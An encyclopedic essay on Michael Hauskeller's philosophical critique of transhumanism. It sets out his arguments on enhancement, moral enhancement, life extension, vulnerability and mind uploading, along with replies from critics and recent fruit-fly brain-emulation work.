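# Michael Hauskeller's Critique of Transhumanism and Mind Uploading

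## Who Hauskeller is and what he argues against

Michael Hauskeller is a German philosopher at the University of Liverpool and a long-standing critic of transhumanism, the view that humans can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. Transhumanists hope for radical enhancement, technological change that extends human capacities or lifespan far beyond their present range. Some also hope for mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer or other artificial medium. Hauskeller thinks transhumanists have not shown that radical enhancement would make people better, that an uploaded mind would be the original person, or that the future they describe deserves their hopes.

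In his University of Liverpool staff profile, *Michael Hauskeller*, Hauskeller calls himself a generalist and admits that he has little interest in working out what is "permissible or impermissible". He suspects that people who argue about such things are really arguing about who they want to be and what sort of world they want to live in. So when he considers a drug that adds a century to life, he first asks whether the extra century would be worth having. He is not campaigning for a ban, and he asks whether anyone may sell the drug only later, if at all.

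### Career and writings

Hauskeller was a prolific author in German before he wrote about enhancement. He was born in Mönchengladbach in 1964, according to RelBib's library record *Hauskeller, Michael 1964-*, and his books of the 1990s deal with Alfred North Whitehead, Schopenhauer's ethics, the history of ethics, and how people sense the atmosphere of a place. Atmosphere is also a central concept in the aesthetics of Gernot Böhme (1937–2022), a philosopher of nature who worked in Darmstadt. Hauskeller wrote a chapter for a 1997 volume on the phenomenology of nature that Böhme co-edited, and in 1998 he and two others edited *Naturerkenntnis und Natursein*, a collection in Böhme's honour. Phenomenology describes things as people experience them, before any theory explains them. Hauskeller still took this approach two decades later in *Ephemeroi* (2019), where he asks what it is like to be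 a transhumanist.

By 2012 he was at the University of Exeter. An author note, The Philosophical Salon's *About Michael Hauskeller*, describes him as an associate professor there and head of a joint department of sociology, philosophy and anthropology. By 2016 he was a full professor. He moved to Liverpool in January 2018 to run the philosophy department, as he told the university's news pages in Jones (2018), *Researcher in Focus*. Panayiota Vassilopoulou now runs the department, but Hauskeller remains a professor and, according to the University of Liverpool's *Staff* page, co-directs the Olaf Stapledon Research Centre for Speculative Futures. Although Hauskeller criticises transhumanism, the centre is named after a philosopher and science fiction writer whom Nick Bostrom, probably the movement's best-known academic defender, counts among its forerunners in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*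 (2005).

Hauskeller dates his interest in transhumanism to 2007. The University of Liverpool's *Research outputs* lists a 2009 article on transhumanist arguments from human nature, but his best-known series of texts on the subject begins in 2010 with a short reply to Stefan Sorgner, who had found a close kinship between Nietzsche's "overhuman" and the posthuman. The reply appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, where transhumanists also published, including Bostrom, whose history had appeared there five years earlier. In 2012 Hauskeller published *Reinventing Cockaigne*, on utopian themes in transhumanist writing (Cockaigne is the medieval land of plenty), and *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, on uploading. He then published three books, *Better Humans?* in 2013, *Sex and the Posthuman Condition* in 2014, and *Mythologies of Transhumanism* in 2016, which examines how far transhumanist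 arguments depend on the stories around them. In 2018 he and Lewis Coyne, a former doctoral student, edited a critical collection on moral enhancement, the attempt to make people behave better by biological means.

Most of what he has published since is about death and the meaning of life. In the interview with Jones, he explains this apparent shift by saying that a change to the human condition counts as an enhancement only relative to some purpose, and that people disagree about which purposes are worth pursuing. On this view, the enhancement debate has always been about meaning, and nobody can settle it without saying what makes a life worth living. *The Meaning of Life and Death*, on ten classic thinkers, appeared in 2019, followed by a collection called *Death and Meaning* in 2021, *Meaning in Life: A Subjectivist Account* in March 2025, and a book of invented Socratic dialogues on the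 same theme that December.

He still does some work on the older topic. Also in December 2025, he and Liam Shore published a paper on the ethics of epigenetic age testing, which estimates how fast a body is ageing from chemical marks on its DNA. His 2026 publications include a chapter on suicide and meaning, and his book about how to treat dead bodies is due in 2027.

Hauskeller's 2025 account of meaning may create a problem for his critique of transhumanism. By his own summary, it holds that living a meaningful life means experiencing one's life as meaningful. If so, an enhanced 400-year-old who finds her life full of meaning is right about it, and a critic who thinks she has lost something must argue that on other grounds.

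### What transhumanists want, and why

The fullest short statement of the position Hauskeller criticises is Bostrom's *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), published by the World Transhumanist Association. It defines transhumanism as a movement whose members think that "fundamentally improving the human condition" is possible and desirable through applied reason, above all by developing and making widely available technologies that would end ageing and strengthen people's minds and bodies. It also defines transhumanism as the study of the dangers of such technologies, a part of the definition that critics tend to skip. Bostrom accepts that some of the technologies he looks forward to could threaten human survival.

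Transhumanists use the word "posthuman" for a possible future being whose capacities greatly exceed those of any present human. The word does not imply that ordinary humans have died out. Bostrom says a posthuman might be a biological human after many small alterations, an upload with improvements, or an artificial intelligence that was never human. The attractions he describes include an intellect as far above any human genius as humans are above other primates, freedom from disease and ageing, control over one's own moods, a greater capacity for love and art, and states of consciousness that no present brain can reach. He concedes that speculation about the details of posthuman life will probably fail.

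The argument starts from the point, on which everybody agrees, that curing a disease is good for the patient and the family. But curing diseases one at a time will not lengthen healthy life very much, so medicine should also learn to slow ageing itself, or to replace the cells and tissues that wear out. Bostrom gives a materialist answer to the worry that human nature is off limits. If people consist of matter that obeys the same physical laws as everything else, then in principle they can learn to alter themselves as they alter other things. The FAQ also answers the objection that the result would no longer be human. It says that people are valuable for their ideals, their experiences and the lives they lead, not for the shape of their bodies or the details of their biology.

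Others have made the case more passionately. Max More, who founded the libertarian-leaning "extropian" branch of the movement, announced in *A Letter to Mother Nature* (1999) that humans would "no longer tolerate the tyranny of aging and death". The inventor Ray Kurzweil collected examples of exponential growth in one technology after another, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he projected the curves forward to give a timetable for when "our mortality will be in our own hands". Bostrom is more reserved, and notes that transhumanists disagree over whether any such sudden change is coming.

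Bostrom's history of the movement covers the eugenics programmes of the last century, including the forced sterilisation of about 64,000 people in the United States between 1907 and 1963. He places transhumanism closer to the liberal John Stuart Mill than to Nietzsche. He also puts great weight on individual choice, arguing that people who prefer to stay as they are should be free to do so and that others should respect their decision.

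Hauskeller defines transhumanists broadly. By his test, which Levin (2024) adopts in *Transhumanism Is Dangerously Unradical*, a transhumanist is anyone who urges radical enhancement and sees no problem in ceasing to be human, whatever they call themselves. This includes bioethicists such as John Harris and Julian Savulescu. It might even exclude Julian Huxley, the biologist who seems to have coined the word, since he wrote in 1957 of "man remaining man, but transcending himself". The test is sensible because a label is easy to disown, but it groups together positions that may need separate rebuttals. Levin takes these bioethicists to hold that stopping short of maximum enhancement would be irrational, and an argument against that position may not work against Bostrom's, which leaves the choice to each person.

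### Uploading, and two meanings of "the same"

On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2013), the philosopher John Danaher explains why uploading can look like the next step in what doctors already do, before turning to Hauskeller's doubts about it. People already live with artificial limbs, artificial retinas and cochlear implants. Such parts are often easier to maintain than the ones they replace, so it can seem arbitrary to stop short of the brain.

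*Can we upload our minds?* (Danaher, 2013) distinguishes two main ways mind uploading might work. In gradual replacement, a surgeon swaps a small patch of a patient's brain for a chip that does the same job, waits a month, and swaps the next patch, continuing until no living brain tissue is left. The patient goes about her normal life throughout. In scanning and copying, a machine records the structure of a person's brain and destroys the brain, and a computer elsewhere starts to run the recording. The computer would be running a whole brain emulation, a software model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain does.

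People who expect uploading to produce a mind usually rely on functionalism, the theory that a mind consists in the functional relations among its parts, whatever the parts are made of. A chess pawn can be ivory or a bottle cap, because what makes it a pawn is how it moves and captures. Likewise, for a functionalist, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and in turn makes a creature wince and want relief. On this view, if silicon can stand in the same relations as neurons, it can be in pain and remember a childhood.

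Even if that is right, it does not follow that the woman in the scanner has survived, because "the same mind" is ambiguous. Two new copies of a book are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, meaning one and the same thing. A thing can also remain numerically identical while its qualities change. If a friend borrows a copy and returns it with a coffee stain, it is still the copy she borrowed, though no longer exactly as it was. Someone who wants to live on after the scan wants numerical identity, because she wants to be there herself. To most people, at least at first, a stranger with her memories and sense of humour seems no substitute.

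Uploading therefore succeeds only if the emulation has a mind, with experiences like those of the original, and that mind belongs to the person who was scanned. Hauskeller doubts both conditions in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, the second more than the first. Others also emphasize the second. In *Mind-upload*, Cappuccio (2017) argues that the real difficulty is the assumption that a mind reduced to an abstract pattern could still be one particular, countable thing, which has little to do with functionalism. A reader judging Hauskeller's case can thus accept functionalism entirely and still not know whether they would survive being uploaded.

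### A secular critic, and how he argues

Hauskeller argues from what Jonny Anomaly, in his review of *Better Humans?*, calls a "broadly secular humanist perspective". Opponents of enhancement often have religious reasons, or seem to, and transhumanists are used to answering the charge of playing God, but Hauskeller does not make it. Anomaly thinks the book's chief merit is its effort to restate religious-sounding objections in terms a non-believer could accept. The hardest to restate is the political philosopher Michael Sandel's idea that people should receive life as a gift, which Anomaly doubts anyone can defend without assuming a giver. Bostrom calls transhumanism an extension of humanism, so both sides claim the humanist tradition, and they disagree about whether caring about human beings means caring about their limits too.

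Other sceptics include Nicholas Agar, whose book against radical enhancement Hauskeller reviewed in 2011, and Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher of life and responsibility, to whom he devoted a chapter in 2015. Anomaly complains that Hauskeller's arguments are "almost entirely negative". His former students at Exeter might recognise that description. In the University of Liverpool's *Sexagesimus*, a set of tributes for his sixtieth birthday, Peter Sjöstedt-Hughes recalls fortnightly meetings at which the group pulled apart paper after paper and seldom accepted an argument. He remembers them as the best part of university life.

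The negative case rests on three sorts of support, and they fail in different ways.

Some of Hauskeller's critique is about value. He may say, for instance, that a more compassionate person could end up less cheerful, so that a gain in one good trait brings a loss in another. Part of this claim is factual, and the example would fail if researchers found a way to deepen compassion without reducing cheerfulness. The rest is a judgment about whether the gain outweighs the loss. An opponent can accept the loss but deny that it settles the question, as Anomaly does in arguing that a side effect doesn't by itself make a change worse for someone overall, just as it doesn't with other medicine. To show that a change is not worth wanting, rather than just that it has a drawback, Hauskeller needs a view of what matters in life that his opponents have some reason to share.

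On uploading, Hauskeller relies on thought experiments, imagined cases in which readers judge whether someone is still the same person. New data will not help much to test these judgments, because an emulation with all of a person's memories would say it was that person whether or not it was. A thought experiment can instead be challenged for a flaw in its construction. Its description may assume the answer, or the verdict may change when someone alters a detail that should not matter. The reasoning, applied consistently, may also imply that nobody survives a night of dreamless sleep, and most people would reject the reasoning rather than accept that conclusion.

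Hauskeller's close reading of transhumanist texts is the easiest part of his critique to check, because anyone can compare it with the texts. A critic could show that he quoted the excitable writers and passed over the careful ones, or that he mistook a guess for a prophecy. Even if his reading is fair and transhumanists are retelling old stories about paradise and eternal youth, that helps explain why the idea appeals to them, but not whether ageing can be slowed or whether slowing it would be good. Pointing out the parallel doesn't expose much either, since Bostrom opens his own history of the movement with Gilgamesh looking for the herb of immortality at the bottom of the sea.

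## Does enhancement make a person or a life better?

In his *Introduction* to *Better Humans?*, Hauskeller (2013) starts from a question the molecular biologist James Watson asked in 1998, which was why scientists shouldn't make better human beings by adding genes if they could. Objecting seems silly when the question is put this way, because nobody can be against making something better. Hauskeller then examines the phrase "human enhancement", which suggests that improving one ability also improves the human being. He doubts, for example, that a pill that keeps someone awake makes that person a better human being.

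Hauskeller's central claim is that people can be better at something, but no one can be simply a better human. Finn Janning, who reviewed the book for *Metapsychology* in 2014, picks out the example of a tennis player who beats strong opponents, which makes her a good tennis player but not a good human being. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, a chapter he also published in 2013, Hauskeller compares people with cars. Japanese cars may be more economical and German cars safer, but it is futile to argue about which is better as a car unless cars have exactly one purpose. If buyers can't agree about cars, which engineers built for a purpose, people seem unlikely to agree about what makes a better human, whom nobody built. Watson hoped genetics would rid the world of "stupid children" and "ugly girls", while other people would want to remove cruelty first.

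This is a good reason to distrust the phrase, but it doesn't rule out changes that are improvements for particular people. Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane avoid the universal standard by comparing a person only with her earlier self. As an article in The Philosopher explains, they define an enhancement as any change to a person's biology or psychology that leaves her better off than she was. This definition blurs the line between enhancement and treatment, since antidepressants for a depressed patient would count as enhancement.

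Hauskeller would say that this only shifts the difficulty to deciding what makes a person better off. He considers happiness the most plausible measure, but points out that people are poor at predicting what produces it. One of his examples is a 2011 study by Glaser and colleagues, which found that children with higher IQs at eight were more likely to have depressive symptoms from thirteen onwards. This correlation casts doubt on the assumption that cleverer people are happier, though it is little evidence of what a drug would do, since none of the children had been enhanced.

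### Trade-offs and control

The same uncertainty arises when a person becomes more compassionate but less cheerful. A drug that deepened a woman's compassion would make her notice and feel more of the suffering around her. If any increase in compassion or cheerfulness reduces the other, no drug can give her more of both.

Anomaly accepts this as fairly uncontroversial and expects people to choose the package of traits they most want. Some would gain from more drive, others from a greater ability to relax and enjoy what they have already done. A hospice volunteer who fears she has gone numb might want the compassion drug, while a man who finds the evening news too distressing to watch might want a drug with the opposite effect. Both could choose without a theory of what makes a better human. Hauskeller's own point about context supports Anomaly's view, because if "better" depends on what a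 person is trying to do, then a person who knows her aims can often judge what would be better for her.

Andy Miah, reviewing the book for *Times Higher Education* in 2013, adds that people already make such choices. They drink coffee to stay alert, and laser surgery leaves some with sharper than normal sight.

Defenders of enhancement often say that they want people to have more control over their memories and emotions, not more memory or emotion. In *Cognitive Enhancement* Hauskeller replies that to have an emotion is to be moved by something outside one's control, and that this is how emotions connect people to the world. If someone could be happy or sad at will, her happiness would be fabricated and no longer about anything. Memories that she could keep or delete as she pleased would likewise be fictions. On this view, control destroys the good it was supposed to improve, so there is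 no benefit to weigh against the harm.

But the argument depends on complete control over our feelings, which hardly anyone has proposed. People already calm themselves down by going for a walk, and any anger that remains is still anger about something. A drug that made the walk unnecessary would give its user somewhat more control, but she would not be inventing her feelings. Several of Hauskeller's arguments are likewise persuasive about extreme enhancements but much less so about moderate ones.

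### Goodness by prescription

Moral goodness is the obvious candidate for something that makes a person better as a human being, and not just better at a task. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson want research into how to produce it. They argue that people evolved to cooperate in small groups and so are badly prepared for problems like climate change, which require sacrifices for strangers and for people not yet born. They also fear that cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement would produce cleverer terrorists, and they have suggested making moral enhancement compulsory. John Harris, usually their ally, objected sharply that they were giving up freedom for security.

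Hauskeller grants that altering hormones and brain chemistry can strengthen people's sense of fairness, but his first concern is that it may also harm other parts of their behaviour. The findings on fairness come from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other player refuses. Anomaly reports that the hormone oxytocin led proposers to make more generous offers and responders to accept lower ones, and Hauskeller mentions a study suggesting that SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, may have similar effects. An offer in a laboratory game is weak evidence of how someone will treat her neighbours over ten years, so these results don't show that a drug can improve anyone's character.

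It isn't even clear that these effects are moral improvements. A responder who accepts a stingy offer may have become more forgiving, or she may just have stopped standing up to unfairness. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, objects that calling such effects "moral enhancement" assumes a contested account of what acting morally is. By the same reasoning, he notes, alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana would also make people more moral. There seems to be no neutral measure of "better" in moral enhancement either, which supports Hauskeller's general claim where it looked weakest.

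If the drugs worked but only some people took them, Hauskeller worries that the stingy could exploit the generous until cooperation broke down. The natural remedy is to treat everyone, but his second objection is to that. He writes that people whom others had engineered to be good would be "mere puppets hanging from strings". The main problem would be that somebody else had decided what evil was and programmed them accordingly, more than that they couldn't do evil.

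Anomaly finds this implausible because evolution has already given people moral dispositions they never chose. He thinks it strange to suppose that altering them deliberately would reduce anyone's ability to act as she wishes. Hauskeller has an answer, in a passage that John Danaher quotes in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2016). He concedes that people may never have had control over how they feel and think, but says that with moral enhancement "others have gained control over them". A ministry of health, for example, might have plans for the people it enhances, which evolution does not.

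Danaher doesn't see why influences from other people should be worse than those from genes or luck. Parents and teachers have great power over children and use it to shape their morals, yet few people object, because a good education ends by making the child their equal. Moral enhancement might do the same if it helped people understand and respond to moral reasons. This is a fair reply to the idea that all such shaping is domination, but Hauskeller still has a narrower, serious worry that those who choose the drug may choose it for their own convenience, since a government, for example, would welcome citizens who accept stingy offers.

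That worry has little force against someone who chooses the treatment for herself, so Hauskeller tries to extend it to her case. He says her earlier self would have power over her later self, as another person would, and she would resemble someone who had signed herself into slavery for life. Danaher answers that every large decision, such as the choice of a school, binds the later self to some degree, and that if the treatment leaves her really wanting to do good, it's hard to see what she has lost. The comparison with slavery also overlooks an important difference, since a master can keep giving new orders but the earlier self can give none after the treatment.

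### Little Alex

Hauskeller later illustrated the issue with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Doctors treat Alex, a violent young man, by giving him drugs that make him feel sick while they force him to watch violent films. Afterwards he still has violent urges, but nausea stops him acting on them. The prison chaplain doubts that this counts as goodness. Anyone who sides with the chaplain seems to be saying that the bad can be better than the good, a puzzle Hauskeller calls the "Little Alex" problem.

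In a 2013 article, he spells out the ranking that this view requires. The best world is one where people are free to do wrong but choose to do right. The second is one where they are free and sometimes do wrong, the third is one where they always do right because they can't do otherwise, and the worst is one where they do wrong and have no freedom. The view depends on putting the second world above the third. Hauskeller (2017), in *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?*, admits that this looks paradoxical but defends it, with a ranking that now has six levels. According to Danaher's post, he also concedes that no watertight argument supports it and that people must consult their moral intuitions.

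Danaher's intuitions go the other way, at least when the stakes are high. Nobody thinks better of a murderer for having murdered freely, and a world that leaves a torturer of children free to continue does not seem better than one that stops him. The debate closely follows an old one in theology, where believers explain evil as a consequence of free will and sceptics ask whether free will is worth so much evil. In the published version of his critique, Danaher (2018) concludes that moral freedom is probably not good in itself. He calls it an "axiological catalyst", roughly something that affects the value of other things. Freedom may make an act of kindness worth more, for example, but it adds nothing to the worth of a murder.

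This doesn't quite refute Hauskeller's ranking. His second world contains freely chosen kindness as well as freely chosen cruelty, and it might still be better if there is enough kindness and little cruelty. But then the ranking depends on how much harm people do with their freedom, so he can't settle it in advance.

Alex is also an unusual case, because the therapy leaves his desires alone but blocks him from acting on them. A different treatment might change what he wants, or help him see why violence is wrong, and on many accounts of free will he would then act freely when he behaved well. Such a treatment might also work imperfectly, leaving him less inclined to violence but still capable of it. Hauskeller's argument is about losing the possibility of doing wrong, and in that case Alex would still have it.

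### A longer life, and a given one

Hauskeller first presents the case for life extension with some sympathy. In *Living longer* (2013), the sixth chapter of *Better Humans?*, he observes that people prefer life to death so strongly and so generally that turning down an indefinite extension would seem irrational. He then separates the question of whether death is an evil from the question of whether a longer life would be a better one. On the first, he sides with the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who thought that being dead could neither harm nor benefit people who no longer experience anything. On the second, he has two arguments that a longer life would not be better.

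One argument comes from Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Hauskeller takes the principle "if we can abolish death, we will do so" and argues that a crowded world with scarce resources couldn't survive if everyone adopted it. Anomaly replies that Hauskeller has stated the principle badly. A Kantian maxim includes a purpose and the relevant circumstances, and everyone could follow the maxim of extending their lives if resources are abundant enough. Anomaly is right, so the real dispute is about how many people the planet can support when few of them die, which Kant's principle can't settle.

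Hauskeller's other argument concerns boredom. He thinks new experiences would become rarer and poorer however good the extra years were, since "we cannot endlessly continue looking upon the world with fresh eyes". Larry Temkin's *Is Living Longer Living Better?* (2011) discusses earlier versions of this worry from Bernard Williams and from Leon Kass, who feared that people would lose a motive for great work if they no longer had to face death.

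Anomaly calls this a deep problem. He thinks it is an open question whether people could also engineer themselves to keep taking delight in things, and adds that many would like the chance to find out. If they failed, suicide would remain possible, as Hauskeller concedes. Hauskeller could say that engineered delight is the sort of fabricated happiness he objects to. He would need to make that reply carefully, though, because a child's delight in puddles also depends on her brain chemistry, and nobody thinks it is fake.

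The argument concerns endless life, but current research has nearer aims. Han and de Magalhães (2026), in *The ethics case for longevity science*, describe the prospect as delaying chronic disease and lengthening the healthy part of life. Possible boredom after thousands of years would be an odd reason to refuse twenty more healthy ones.

Hauskeller's defence of Michael Sandel's idea of life as a gift concerns the wish for more, whatever the amount. To the objection that a gift needs a giver, he replies that people can be grateful for being alive and healthy without thanking anybody, and he insists that this gratitude is real, not metaphorical. Anomaly accepts this use of the word but thinks it robs Sandel's argument of all its force, because someone can be very glad to be alive and still take up running or take a pill.

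Danaher finds more in Hauskeller's critique. In a 2013 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he explains that Hauskeller is criticizing the attitude behind enhancement, the belief that everything about oneself is there to be altered. Hauskeller thinks this attitude weakens gratitude, and with it social solidarity, presumably because people who see their talents as luck are more willing to share with the unlucky. He also thinks it leads people to value things only by comparison. When Bostrom imagines posthuman music that is as much better than Mozart as Mozart is than bad Muzak, Hauskeller takes him to mean that Mozart is good only until something better comes along.

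Bostrom's comparison doesn't commit him to that, since a reader who discovers a greater novelist can go on loving the first one. Danaher suggests that posthumans might exchange one set of goods for another. He is more sympathetic to the idea that a life has a value of its own, whatever other lives were possible, and here Hauskeller's views fit together well. Many philosophers say that death is bad because it deprives people of the good years they would otherwise have had. If the value of a life doesn't depend on comparison with a longer one, that explanation is harder to defend, and the Epicurean view of death looks stronger.

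The philosopher Frances Kamm objected to Sandel that people might seek enhancement without any desire for mastery. A father who wants his daughter to be free of migraines is not trying to master human nature. Hauskeller answers that someone can be subject to the drive to mastery without feeling it as a motive. Danaher is not sure that this answer works. It also makes the charge very hard to refute, because if the father's actual reasons don't count, it isn't clear what he could say in his defence.

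### The short-lived ones

*Ephemeroi* takes its title from a Greek word for human beings that means those who live only for a day. Hauskeller starts from how easily people die, whether from cold, a falling brick or their own stupidity. He says that all harm is in some way a loss of capacity, and that death is the complete and irreversible loss. On his account, a rock or a computer can break but can't be harmed, because its existence doesn't matter to it. An immortal god couldn't be harmed either, because it would have nothing to lose. He uses "existential vulnerability" for the condition in between, that of embodied, mortal beings to whom their own harm and death matter.

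He then argues that this condition is tied to what makes life worth living. It connects people to one another and makes life an adventure, which it could hardly be "if nothing could be lost". In his view, the right response is what his former teacher Gernot Böhme called *Souveränität*. Hauskeller translates this as poise, by which he means the strength to live with the risk of injury without wishing to be some other kind of creature.

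Hauskeller thinks transhumanists lack poise, and he turns one of their favourite accusations against them. They call their critics "bioconservatives" who are afraid of change. He argues that ageing is a slow change and death is the greatest change of all, so the people who want the young to stay young are the ones resisting it. The reversal is neat but doesn't prove much. Anyone who treats an infection is also resisting a change, so we still have to ask whether the change is a bad one.

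Hauskeller's use of Tolstoy raises a deeper problem for his portrait of the transhumanist. He observes that most people accept their death only as an abstract truth, and he retells *The Death of Ivan Ilych*, whose hero is horrified to discover that the truth applies to him, while his family want to get on with their lives. Hauskeller says that transhumanists suffer from their mortality much as Ivan does, but a few lines later he wants to tell them to "get a grip", which is close to what Ivan's family would have liked to tell him. If the comparison holds, transhumanists have grasped something that others avoid. Hauskeller might answer that Ivan had only days left, whereas most transhumanists are in good health and could be enjoying it.

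Liedo and Rueda (2021) accept much of Hauskeller's picture but deny that it counts against transhumanism as such. Hauskeller commented on a draft of their paper, *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability*. They distinguish ontological vulnerability, the fragility everyone shares, from social vulnerability, which varies with circumstances. Children depend on the decisions of adults, for example, and poverty or discrimination exposes some people to far more violence than others. Hauskeller writes about the shared kind. Someone who thinks only about that kind may miss harms that people could do something about, as well as new ones that enhancement might bring, such as a division between the genetically rich and the genetically poor.

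Liedo and Rueda also distinguish strong from weak transhumanism. Strong transhumanism, which they find in Max More's letter to Mother Nature, looks forward to leaving the human condition behind. Weak transhumanism gives up the hurry to direct evolution, the preference for high technology over social remedies, and the utopian promises. It still aims to reduce harm, by biological enhancement where that works best, and it values the care that people give one another because they are fragile. Hauskeller could reasonably ask whether a movement without those commitments is still the one he was criticising. But Liedo and Rueda accept that enhancement might one day turn humanity into a new species, which he would not welcome.

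Even the strong sort of enhancement could not make people invulnerable. Coeckelbergh (2011), in *Vulnerable Cyborgs*, argues that enhancement would change people's vulnerabilities without removing them. An uploaded mind would depend on machines that can fail, and any being that cares about something outside itself can suffer by losing it. He also claims that even an attempt to reduce vulnerability overall is bound to fail, because a new disease appears for every one that medicine conquers. This goes too far, since far fewer children die than two centuries ago, and new diseases have not cancelled that gain. Liedo and Rueda are more careful, treating vulnerability as a matter of degree and expecting posthumans to have less of it but always some. Bostrom himself has written that a posthuman "could be vulnerable, dependent, and limited".

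Once we accept that vulnerability comes in degrees, it is hard to find anything in *Ephemeroi* that counts against reducing harm. Hauskeller himself doesn't seem to oppose reducing it. He quotes George Orwell's account of a Paris hospital in 1929, where patients gathered to grin at a man in agony under a mustard poultice, and he plainly thinks the patients there deserved better. He says that medicine shouldn't try to prolong life as long as possible, but many doctors unfamiliar with transhumanism would agree when a patient has no hope of recovery.

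Hauskeller's argument is a reason not to want to be invulnerable, but it isn't a reason not to want to live to 300. A woman with that life expectancy could still slip on ice or lose a friend, and she would risk losing more years of life each time she crossed a road. Hauskeller gives no reason to think that a life of eighty years has the right amount of danger.

Hauskeller might fall back on his complaint about transhumanists' attitude, that nothing is ever good enough for them. Researchers could test this psychological claim by checking whether people who hope to live to 150 enjoy their present lives less than other people do. He offers no evidence that they do.

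## Would an uploaded mind be the same person?

In *My Brain, My Mind, and I* (*International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, June 2012), Hauskeller raises four doubts about uploading. The emulation might not be conscious. If it were conscious, its experience might not resemble the original's. Even if its experience were identical, it might be somebody else. And even if it were the same self, life without a body might not be worth having.

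### Would the emulation be conscious?

Uploaders need functionalism to be true, but the philosopher Ned Block raised a standard objection to it. He imagined the people of China acting as a brain, with each person following strict rules for responding to the others, as a neuron responds to its neighbours. If functionalism is true, the country should then have a mind, which most people find absurd. Hauskeller agrees that it looks absurd but does not rely on the objection. He points out that nobody has tried the experiment, so nobody can rule out that it would work. He takes the same view of John Searle's claim that only an organic brain has the causal powers to produce a mind, calling it "an empirical question" that can't be settled until someone builds an emulation. Danaher agrees, and suspects that Block's case seems absurd mainly because people can't picture what such a system would be like.

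This is generous to the other side, but it isn't clear what the experiment would show. Peter Hankins, discussing the paper in *Downloading Hauskeller* on Conscious Entities, wonders how anyone would test a running emulation for experience. An emulation of a woman who loves coffee would praise the taste of coffee whether or not it tasted anything, because it behaves as she does. Hauskeller is also less neutral in his conclusion, where he says we have no reason to believe in such a mind until we encounter one in something other than a living body. That condition might never be met if we couldn't recognise such a mind.

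David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, tries to make progress without the experiment, using an argument he had published before Hauskeller's paper. Suppose tiny devices replace a patient's neurons one at a time, and each responds to every input just as the neuron did, so her behaviour can't change. Her consciousness must stay, fade or suddenly vanish. If it vanished, replacing a single neuron would have taken her from a full mental life to none. If it faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white while insisting that the sunset was as red as ever. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe, so he thinks her consciousness would most probably stay. The argument is a good reason to take functionalism seriously, though it won't persuade someone who thinks people could be that wrong about their own minds. It also assumes that a device can do everything relevant that a neuron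 does.

Hauskeller's doubt about whether the experience would be similar is weaker. He borrows it from Jorge Luis Borges, who wrote a story about a modern author whose pages match *Don Quixote* word for word but mean something different, and from the philosopher Arthur Danto, who imagined indistinguishable artworks about different things. Two brains with the same structure might also produce different experiences, though Hauskeller himself calls this "perhaps unlikely". Hankins replies that the argument works for books, which get their meaning from people, but probably not for brains, which are the source of that meaning.

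### What the virtual flies test

Hauskeller wants to wait for an emulation, and the best-known attempt to build one so far is of a fruit fly. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. Posts by the company's founders led many people to believe that it had uploaded a fly.

Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes more modest claims. The team connected a published model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to a published model of its body, and the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. But the team set by hand how strongly particular brain cells affect the body, and the walking comes from controllers trained to imitate real flies. The brain model largely omits learning, hormones and internal states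 such as hunger.

About two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington posted a control experiment. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the group connected a virtual fly's body to the wiring of a nematode worm and trained a network to translate the worm's signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. If a worm's brain can move a fly's legs, walking is poor evidence that a fly's brain is controlling them. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that his company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

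Brain maps have improved since. In September 2026, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, the company and its partners published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. Within days, people had connected it to video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that most of these demonstrations don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. One demonstration's creator admitted that his fly could play only the track it had trained on. Mineault also explains that a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but leaves out much else, including the connections' exact strength and delay.

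Human brains are much further off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that nobody had yet recorded every spike from even 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. But AI has helped cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away, though it could come sooner if AI keeps making the mapping cheaper.

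Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to reproduce the behaviour. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make up a memory, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it couldn't.

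That would be a useful test of an emulation's accuracy, but they deliberately leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their report. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* comes closer to Hauskeller's concerns, since it argues that a model without the memories of an individual fly is only a generic model. Even a model with those memories might be only a very good copy.

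### Two readers of *Ulysses*

A functionalist might answer that an exact copy of a mind is that mind. Hauskeller illustrates this answer on his opponents' behalf with James Joyce's *Ulysses*. Two editions can differ in cover, paper and typeface and still contain the same novel. If one copy burns, the novel survives in the other, and it would survive even if it existed only in the memory of someone who had learned it by heart. Perhaps a mind is like the novel and a brain like one of the copies.

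Hauskeller replies that this comparison leaves out the reader. Two people could read *Ulysses* at the same pace, so absorbed that neither thinks about anything else. Their minds would have the same contents for the moment, but they would still be two people. It would be strange if they became one person whenever their thoughts matched and separated again when one felt hungry. So a mind needs a self to have it, much as a book needs a reader, and two selves could conceivably have minds that are exactly alike.

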